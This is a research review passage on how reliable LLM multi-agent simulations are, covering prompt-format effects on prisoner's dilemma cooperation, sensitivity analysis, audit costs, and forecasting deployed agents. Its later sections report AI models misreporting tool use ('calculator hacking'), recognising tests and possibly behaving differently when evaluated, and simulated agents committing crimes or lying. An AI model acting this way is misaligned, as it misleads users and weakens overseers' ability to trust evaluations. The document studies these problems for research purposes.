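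A researcher who runs all four combinations can divide the variation among their results. The overall average is 0.7. The paragraph averages 0.9 and the list 0.5, so the format moves the result 0.2 up or down, which gives a variance of 0.2², or 0.04. The networks average 0.55 and 0.85, so the choice of network moves the result 0.15 up or down, which gives a variance of 0.0225.

If the two effects simply added up, the paragraph on network 1 would give 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.75. The actual figure is 0.9, and each of the other three cells also differs from its prediction by 0.15. The interaction therefore adds another 0.15² = 0.0225.

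| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| **Format** | 0.0400 | 47% |
| **Network** | 0.0225 | 26% |
| **Interaction** | 0.0225 | 26% |

The general formula covers any outcome *Y* and any number of choices *X*₁ to *X*ₖ, as long as the researcher sets each choice independently of the others:

Var(*Y*) = Σ *V*ᵢ + Σ *V*ᵢⱼ + … + *V*₁₂…ₖ

Here *V*ᵢ is the variance of the average outcomes for the different settings of choice *i*, and *V*ᵢⱼ is the variance that choices *i* and *j* together add beyond their separate effects. Later terms measure the variance added by larger combinations. Dividing each term by Var(*Y*) gives its share of the total variance. These shares, called Sobol' indices, add up to 1.

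*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) recommends calculating two figures for each choice. The first-order share, *V*ᵢ/Var(*Y*), is useful for ranking the choices. The total share adds every interaction that involves the choice, and if it is close to zero, the researcher can safely leave that choice fixed. In the example, the network has a first-order share of 26% and a total share of 53%. A low first-order share alone does not justify fixing a choice. If the top row were 0.9 and 0.2 and the bottom row 0.2 and 0.9, both choices would have a first-order share of zero but a total share of 100%.

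The shares also depend on how common each setting is. If nine prompts in ten were paragraphs, the network's first-order share would drop from 26% to 4%, even though the agents would behave as before. Chance can also distort the shares. If runs within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of five runs has a variance of 0.018 from chance alone, almost as much as the network contributes. With 30 runs, that variance falls to 0.003.

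An assumption can account for a large share of the variation without undermining the conclusion. Format is the largest source of variation here, but network 2 has at least as much cooperation as network 1 under both formats. The claim that agents usually cooperate is false in one of the four cells.

### Ten thousand prisoner's dilemmas

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a full grid of this kind in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They combined five models, ten payoff scales, five languages and four pairings of "cooperative" or "selfish" personas (short descriptions of who the agent is meant to be), and played each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games.

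The payoff scale multiplied every penalty in the game by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This only changes the units, so it should not affect the behaviour of an agent that cares only about its penalties. MoralSim's breakdown of variation had no such benchmark, because a different game or opponent can be a good reason to behave differently.

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the scale. Grok 4.20's ranged from 27% to 91%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37% to 45%. Averaging the five models hides most of this effect. The average varied by only 15 points, because some models became more cooperative at scales where others became less so. The interaction between model and scale accounted for three times as much variance as scale alone.

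Oddly, all five models in the grid also cooperated more when given a selfish persona, as long as no penalty was above 1. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues do not establish why. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police. If so, part of the apparent effect of personality comes from the ambiguity of that word.

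### One persona in three formats

The study that tested moral wording also has the widest comparison of prompt formats. Ye and colleagues published it in October 2026, after presenting some of the results in the May position paper that introduced the two kinds of change. Two copies of a model again play the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. Each agent's persona includes instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour, and stay competitive.

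GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as a paragraph, but only 23.0% of the time when it was a bulleted list. With the list, each agent also earned 1.48 fewer points per round, a loss of about half the payoff for mutual cooperation, although the persona included an instruction to maximise their payoff.

The team separately varied the description of the game (standard, moral or risk-based) and the record of earlier rounds (a table or sentences, with or without summary statistics). The results table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

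| | Persona format | Description of the game | Record of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 75.2* | 19.3* | 6.2* |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 77.7* | 3.3* | 2.7 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 36.0* | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 7.7* | 8.8* | 1.0 |

Persona format had by far the largest effect for three of the four models. But the team changed one part of the prompt at a time, the approach that failed in the two-by-two example. Every test of the record used the paragraph persona and the standard description, so the small effects in the last column may not hold for agents with a list persona.

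There is some evidence that the starting point matters. Moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so its cooperation with the standard description was at most 80.7%. Yet the same model with the same paragraph persona reached 98.2% in the persona test, at least 17.5 points higher. This may be because the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is worded differently in the two tests.

### Do the three personas mean the same thing?

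The three versions differ slightly in meaning. The paragraph mentions competitiveness at the end of a sentence, as something to maintain while seeking an advantage. The list makes it a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive", as prominent as maximising payoff. An agent could reasonably interpret the list as a stronger demand to compete.

The table helps test this explanation because it contains the same four instructions as the list, almost word for word. If only the wording mattered, the two should produce similar results. But cooperation was 74 points higher with the table than with the list for GPT-5.2, and 63 points higher for Claude. Gemini's results fit the wording explanation better, since its cooperation fell by about 36 points with both.

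Even the list and the table differ slightly in meaning. The table labels maximising payoff as the "Goal" and being competitive as the "Style", so a model may give less weight to being competitive. A cleaner test would add only line breaks and bullet points to the original paragraph. The results are strong evidence that small changes to a prompt can greatly change behaviour, but weaker evidence that formatting alone can.

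The scoring could also create a difference between formats. Ye et al. and Han et al. both count a reply as defection if the program still cannot read it after retrying. If one format made 10% of replies unreadable, measured cooperation could fall by up to 10 points without any agent choosing differently. This is unlikely to explain a 75-point gap, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

### When agents react to each other

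To test whether interaction enlarges the effect of a prompt, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four scripted opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one copied the model's last move. The table compares the average size of the effect, in percentage points, against these opponents with its size when two copies of the same model played each other.

| | Paragraph or list: scripted opponents | Paragraph or list: each other | Paragraph or table: scripted opponents | Paragraph or table: each other |
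|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

When the agents played each other, the effect of switching between the paragraph and the list grew for three models and shrank for DeepSeek. It probably grew because when one agent defects slightly more often, the other retaliates, and the difference increases over the ten rounds. But interaction greatly reduced the effect of switching between the paragraph and the table for GPT-5.2 and Claude. Whether interaction enlarges an effect therefore depends on both the change and the model.

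GPT-5.2's behaviour with the table shows how this can happen. Against the opponent that always cooperates, it earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph, according to Ye and colleagues' May paper. That is the largest difference the game allows, so it must have defected in almost every round with the table and cooperated in almost every round with the paragraph. Yet two copies with the table cooperated with each other about 97% of the time. A tester would therefore call this agent ruthless after using only scripted opponents, but cooperative after using only self-play.

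However, the comparison is flawed because agents are given different descriptions of their opponents. In the scripted games, they are told that the opponent follows an unknown fixed policy. In the other games, they are told that it is another model with the same prompt framing, so an agent may cooperate because it expects its copy to do the same. Comparing first-round choices would help to separate the effect of this expectation from reactions to the opponent's moves, because neither player has had a chance to react yet.

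The team also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Rewriting the profiles from lists into prose barely changed whether GPT-5.2 agents posted, replied or reposted, but these agents directed more of their replies and reposts at agents with different opinions. DeepSeek agents did the opposite. Here too, the rewriting changed more than the layout, because the list gave an agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 and the prose described it in words.

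The two papers report different effects for other settings in this simulation, even for the same model. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five significantly increased clustering by opinion, but making agents active more often did not. In the October paper, the longer feed had almost no effect, but more frequent activity had a significant effect. The results differed although both papers used 30 runs per condition, so even a sensitivity analysis needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

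### Harmless rewording and overlooked instructions

Many changes of wording make little difference. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), replacing "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" changed a measure of cooperative play by only 0.007. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (Williams and Hosseinichimeh, 2026) simulated an epidemic in which 100 agents decide each day whether to stay at home. Changing "knows about" the virus to "is aware of" it in an agent's prompt made no significant difference, but "learns about" made the agent more cautious, perhaps because the danger sounds new. The study ran each version only five times, so it could have missed a small difference between "knows about" and "is aware of".

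A seemingly minor instruction can also have a large effect. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt the naming game from Flint Ashery and colleagues' study and varied six details of the implementation. In the original prompt, the model is an outside observer predicting a player's choice. When the team addressed the model as the player instead, the share of runs that settled on the letter M rose from 35% to 100%. None of the other changes had a detectable effect, but with 20 runs per version, the experiment could have missed even fairly large effects.

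The original paper mentioned the outside observer, but a reader could easily overlook it. Many papers give less information. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations and found that none fully specified the main request it sent to the language model. Nobody can test whether a result depends on a detail the researchers did not report.

### Matching the checks to the claim

Ye and colleagues organise these checks into a system called TRAILS, short for Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations. It has eight categories of design change and five of representation:

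| Design | Representation |
|---|---|
| Model and its settings | Layout |
| Agents' goals and characteristics | Order and placement of instructions |
| Beliefs and reasoning | Wording and labels |
| Memory | How the prompt shows past events |
| Who can act, when and how | Order of otherwise identical interactions |
| Interventions, such as moderation | |
| Network and platform rules | |
| Size and make-up of the group | |

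For each change, researchers ask whether it corresponds to something real in the situation they are studying. If a conclusion holds only under some realistic conditions, such as certain networks, it is limited to those conditions. If it changes with a detail that has no real counterpart, it depends on the implementation. The claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is one such conclusion. Researchers may also find that a conclusion is robust or that the evidence is inconclusive.

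TRAILS is designed for simulations of people, where the format of a prompt doesn't represent anything about the person. A test of AI agents may need to classify format differently, because developers do write prompts as lists. If a change of format lowers cooperation from 98% to 23%, that drop is part of the product's behavior, so developers need to test the format they will use.

The necessary checks also depend on the strength of the claim. Ye and colleagues distinguish three levels in the May paper:

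- **Exploratory.** "Mixed groups might stop cooperating" is a hypothesis for further study. The researcher should still check that it does not come from a single prompt, model or random start.
- **Mechanism.** "Cooperation fails because defectors spread through hubs" gives a cause. It needs tests with other kinds of agents, memory, interaction rules, networks and measures.
- **Policy.** "Companies should limit teams to four agents" could affect real decisions, so it needs the broadest and most precise checks.

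The paper also advises researchers to start with the choices most closely related to the claimed cause, try several alternatives for each, and test several model families before generalising about LLM agents. Testing several families is especially important because a study that used only DeepSeek would have missed most of the effect of persona format. The weakness of starting with the most closely related choices is that researchers have to guess in advance which ones those are. In the two-by-two example, researchers could reasonably have decided to ignore the network after the first two tests.

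### What a full audit costs

Critics object that checking everything is too expensive. Ye and colleagues reply that weaker claims need fewer checks, but they do not estimate the cost. A rough calculation is possible if each of the 13 TRAILS categories has just two settings and every combination gets 30 runs. At $0.15 per run, the price of the small survival simulation described earlier, the costs would be:

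| | Set-ups | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One change at a time** | 14 | 420 | $63 |
| **Every combination** | 8,192 | 245,760 | about $37,000 |

Larger worlds and more expensive models would cost more to test. Downes and colleagues used about 32,000 model calls to test eight set-ups of a version of the naming game, and combining all their options would have taken 96 set-ups and about 384,000 calls. Testing every combination is more manageable in small games. Ye and colleagues could have combined all their personas, descriptions and records in 36 set-ups per model, or 1,080 games.

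It is cheaper to choose all 13 settings at random for each run. After 1,000 runs, which would cost $150 at the same price, each setting has about 500 runs with each of its two options. If the outcome is a cooperation rate, the margin of error is at most about 6 percentage points for the effect of one setting and 12 for the interaction of two. This is enough to find the large effects, but it could miss an effect that appears only when several settings combine in a particular way. Researchers can also fit a fast statistical model to a limited number of runs and analyse that model instead of the simulation, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes.

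### A procedure for testers

Testers should decide what they are testing before they see any results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that researchers have many choices when they simulate people with LLMs, and that undisclosed flexibility can produce false findings. If a tester tries 20 independent set-ups and none has a real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will give a significant result at the usual 5% level.

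1. **Write down the conclusion and what would refute it.** For example: "Cooperation is at least 10 points higher on network 2 than on network 1, with every model and prompt format tested."
2. **List the choices that could affect it.** Separate changes to the system from changes to its description, and note which ones will vary in actual use.
3. **Fix the details.** Save the exact prompts and model versions, set the number of runs, and decide how to count unreadable replies. Have someone else check that prompts meant to be equivalent really are.
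4. **Measure the effect of chance.** Repeat one unchanged set-up at least 30 times to see how much the results vary.
5. **Look for large effects.** Run random combinations of all the choices, including several models.
6. **Test the important choices together.** Run every combination of the few that matter most, always including the one that the conclusion is about. Use new random starts, so that a lucky result from the previous step does not count twice.
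7. **Check the conclusion in every combination.** Report each model separately, along with the variance shares and the number of unreadable replies.
8. **Narrow the conclusion to the conditions where it held.** In the two-by-two example, network 2 has the required advantage with the list but not with the paragraph, so the tester would have to reject the original claim and report an advantage only for agents with list prompts.

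## Whether results carry over to deployed agents

A result that holds under every change to a simulation may still not hold outside it. The checks researchers need to make depend on what the LLM agents represent. In some studies, the agents stand in for people, such as voters or shoppers. In others, they are samples of a system that someone will deploy, as when a company runs 50 copies of its own assistant to see how they share a server.

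According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), a claim about people requires evidence that the agents behave like people, while in a study of AI behaviour any difference from people is itself informative. For example, most LLMs in Bin Tareaf's public goods game were poor stand-ins for people because, unlike people, they did not contribute less over time, but that result would be useful to a developer who plans to deploy them. A study of AI behaviour does need a sample that matches the deployed system, with the same models and similar instructions, tools and situations.

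### The right average from the wrong individuals

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs as stand-ins for the 1,229 Spanish students who played the prisoner's dilemma on a grid and on a network with hubs. The agents played on the same networks for the same payoffs. They chose between "green" and "brown", which made them less likely to recognise the game.

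Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, first played on the grid, and their cooperation rates differed widely. For the main comparisons, the team chose a version of Llama 4, the model whose behavior was closest to the students' overall. Like the students, its agents cooperated less and less in the early rounds and then settled at a steady level. The table shows the share of rounds in which each player cooperated. The standard deviation measures how much that share varied between players.

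| | Students: average | Students: standard deviation | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid** | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| **Hubs** | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
| **Grid, new neighbours every round** | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
| **Hubs, new neighbours every round** | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

On the grid, the students' cooperation rates varied more than twice as much as the agents'. Most of the agents' variation may be due to chance. If identical agents each cooperated at random 29% of the time for 50 rounds, their cooperation rates would still have a standard deviation of about 0.064. The agents varied more on the fixed network with hubs, perhaps because having anywhere from 2 to 16 neighbours put them in more varied situations.

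The agents also followed different rules from the students. After cooperating on the grid, agents and students with the same level of cooperation among their neighbours differed by an average of 39 percentage points in their probability of cooperating again. After defecting, the agents responded to their neighbours in the opposite way to the students. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced the 39-point gap to 25 points.

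The agreement on the grid is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team used data from the grid to pick the best of nine models. The hub network is a fairer test because the team didn't use it to choose the model, and there the agents' average was 9 points too low.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a matching average may be enough to forecast a similar situation, but not to predict how people would respond to a change. For example, whether showing people their neighbours' choices increases cooperation would depend on the rules that the model got wrong. These errors don't make the simulation a worse test of Llama 4 agents themselves.

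### How far off a forecast can be

The best evidence on simulating AI agents comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of assistants that each talk to one user. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real conversations after OpenAI released the new model.

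The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, most forecasts were within a factor of five of the real rate of misbehaviour, and many were within a factor of two. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts usually predicted the direction correctly. But for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model.

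The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulated environment. The large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

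### What a group test usually leaves out

Tools are therefore one of the first things a simulation should copy, because an unreleased agent cannot safely practise on live systems. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks. At first, a judge model comparing a real and a simulated session picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator could use the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. Most of the games in the earlier experiments had no tools.

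Deployed agents also have private instructions from different owners. In most experiments, one research team writes every prompt, often with the same wording for all the agents. Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how much agents cooperate, so a group whose owners write in different styles could behave unlike any group whose agents all have the same prompt. Testers could sample real users' instructions, with permission, and assign them to agents at random.

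The stakes are also lower in a simulation. An agent that crashes a simulated server harms nobody, and it may be able to tell that the server isn't real. Its owner also has no reason to step in, whereas a user who loses money because of a deployed agent might rewrite its prompt the same day.

Agents usually build up longer histories in real use than in tests. After incidents with a long-running model led OpenAI to pause the model's internal use, the company advised that tests should reflect how long agents work in deployment. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the makers of Emergence World compare ordinary short tests to exams and argue that long, open simulations reveal more about behaviour in the real world. Running for weeks does bring a test closer to deployment in length, but nobody has compared the simulated towns' crime rates with those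 of working agents.

Finally, developers replace the models behind agents every few months, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that altering a model's alignment was enough to change how much it cooperated. A single model's behaviour may also drift. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although system prompt updates could explain some of this. A group of agents therefore needs retesting whenever a member's model or instructions change.

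### Models can usually recognise a test

Agents may behave differently if they know researchers are testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be from a test than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors.

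Games are especially easy for models to recognise. The latest version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of 576 simulation studies, tested whether six recent models could infer each study's purpose from its instructions. They succeeded 65% of the time overall, 84% for social dilemmas and other strategic games, and 91% for games about public goods and shared resources.

A test can still be fair if the agent recognises the game, because a deployed assistant may also realise that a busy server is a public goods problem. The test misleads only if the agent acts differently because it believes that nothing real is at stake. Li and colleagues point out that the error can go either way, since a model may behave well to pass the test or badly because its actions have no consequences.

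### Does recognition change what they do?

Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test when asked, but not whether this changes their behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) altered models' internal activity to try to change whether they believed they were being tested. Their safety-related behaviour changed, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Anthropic used a similar method to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to say that it was being tested. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this made the model more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

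One team found that adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Another found that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The second result is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined.

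These experiments tested models one at a time. The closest evidence about groups comes from *The PIMMUR Principles*, which repeats five published simulations after removing flaws in their design. One simulation tested a theory that relationships among three people tend towards balance, for example because the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. When the prompt listed who liked whom, 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, 34.4% of the groups ended up balanced. Agents recognising the theory may not fully explain the difference, since they also had less information in the second version.

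Another of the five bears on the conformity experiments. An agent's odds of changing its answer were about 1.5 times as high when it read a count of other agents' choices as when it heard their opinions in a discussion. This is another reason to suspect that the bare lists of opinions in De Marzo and colleagues' study exaggerated conformity. But not every result disappeared after the redesign. In a simulation of how social networks grow, a few agents still collected far more friends than the rest.

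Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a simulation as a test by starting it from a real conversation. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, often because of signs such as exam-style questions. It gave that label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations that began with a real one.

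### Few forecasts for groups

No published study seems to have forecast how a group of interacting agents would behave and then compared the forecast with what the same group did in deployment. The method that worked for single assistants does not transfer easily, because it keeps the past conversation fixed and generates one reply. In a group, the other agents would react to that reply, and retaliation or copying could build up over many rounds.

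Researchers have also observed deployed agents without first forecasting their behavior. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They found that 91.4% of the agents that posted never returned to their own threads, and that only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. The simulated agents in Smallville, by contrast, formed relationships and went to a party together.

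The two sets of agents worked under very different conditions, so this contrast is not a failed forecast. Smallville's agents had memories and personal goals. A typical Moltbook agent kept no memory between sessions, and every 30 minutes it fetched a checklist from the platform and followed it. Agents mostly ignored advice to upvote good posts until the platform added upvoting to the checklist, and daily posts halved after the checklist was redesigned in March. Other things may have changed at the same time, but a simulation without the checklist would probably have missed much of what the agents did.

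As with Llama 4, the choice of measure matters. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Moltbook shows many of the same statistical patterns as human communities. A simulation could therefore reproduce those patterns and still misrepresent whether agents hold conversations. It is also uncertain how many Moltbook posts people wrote or prompted themselves.

The operator of a shared online service could run a proper comparison. Before a new assistant arrived, it would simulate the service with the expected mix of models, tools and owners' instructions, then publish forecasts of:

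- the share of jobs that finish, and the delay for everyone else;
- the spread of requests between agents, since a few greedy ones can hide behind a modest average;
- how much an agent slows down when the service does;
- the effect of a planned change, such as a lower limit for each user.

After the release, the operator would compare these figures with its logs and with a forecast of no change. If the forecast was wrong, it could rerun the simulation with the real instructions and then with the real tools to see which makes the results match the logs.

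The main difficulty is getting enough observations, because all the agents on one service count as a single group, however many there are. The study would need many services, or many separate periods on one service.

### Is an unvalidated simulation worth anything?

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), the best-known critique of this research, argues that most of it lacks any such check. It reviewed 35 papers that simulate people with LLMs. In 15 of them, the only validation was subjective, such as asking whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable, and some researchers asked another LLM. Most of the papers relied on a single run.

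Even careful comparisons often tested features that mattered little to the research question. For example, researchers studying how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network may check whether simulated posts are worded like real ones, although the algorithm's effect depends on when and how users react to each other. Larooij and Törnberg instead ask for operational validity, meaning that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose.

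Simple models can be useful even when they are inaccurate. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation doesn't accurately represent any real city, but it is simple enough that readers can follow how the pattern arises from the agents' rules. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that LLM simulations can be useful in this way, because nobody fully understands why a language model makes a particular choice.

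The review covers only simulations in which models stand in for people, so some of its objections, such as the risk that models portray minorities as stereotypes, matter much less for tests of AI agents. Its objections to single runs and unexplained results apply to both kinds of study.

A simulation can expose a possible failure without predicting how often it will happen. This is consistent with operational validity, which depends on what the simulation is for. If an assistant in a simulated town lies about being out of money, it is capable of that lie, and its developer can start looking for a fix without knowing how often it would lie in deployment. OpenAI took this approach with its long-running model, building tests from failures it had already seen. It reports that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

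The reply works when the simulated agents are samples of the agents being studied, but not when they stand in for people, since a language model that panics while playing a voter doesn't show how real voters would behave. The simulated situation must also be one that could arise in deployment, which is doubtful for some of the crimes in Emergence World.

A simulation without failures is much weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. To set priorities, developers also need to know whether a failure will happen every day or once in ten years, and a list of possible failures doesn't include that information.
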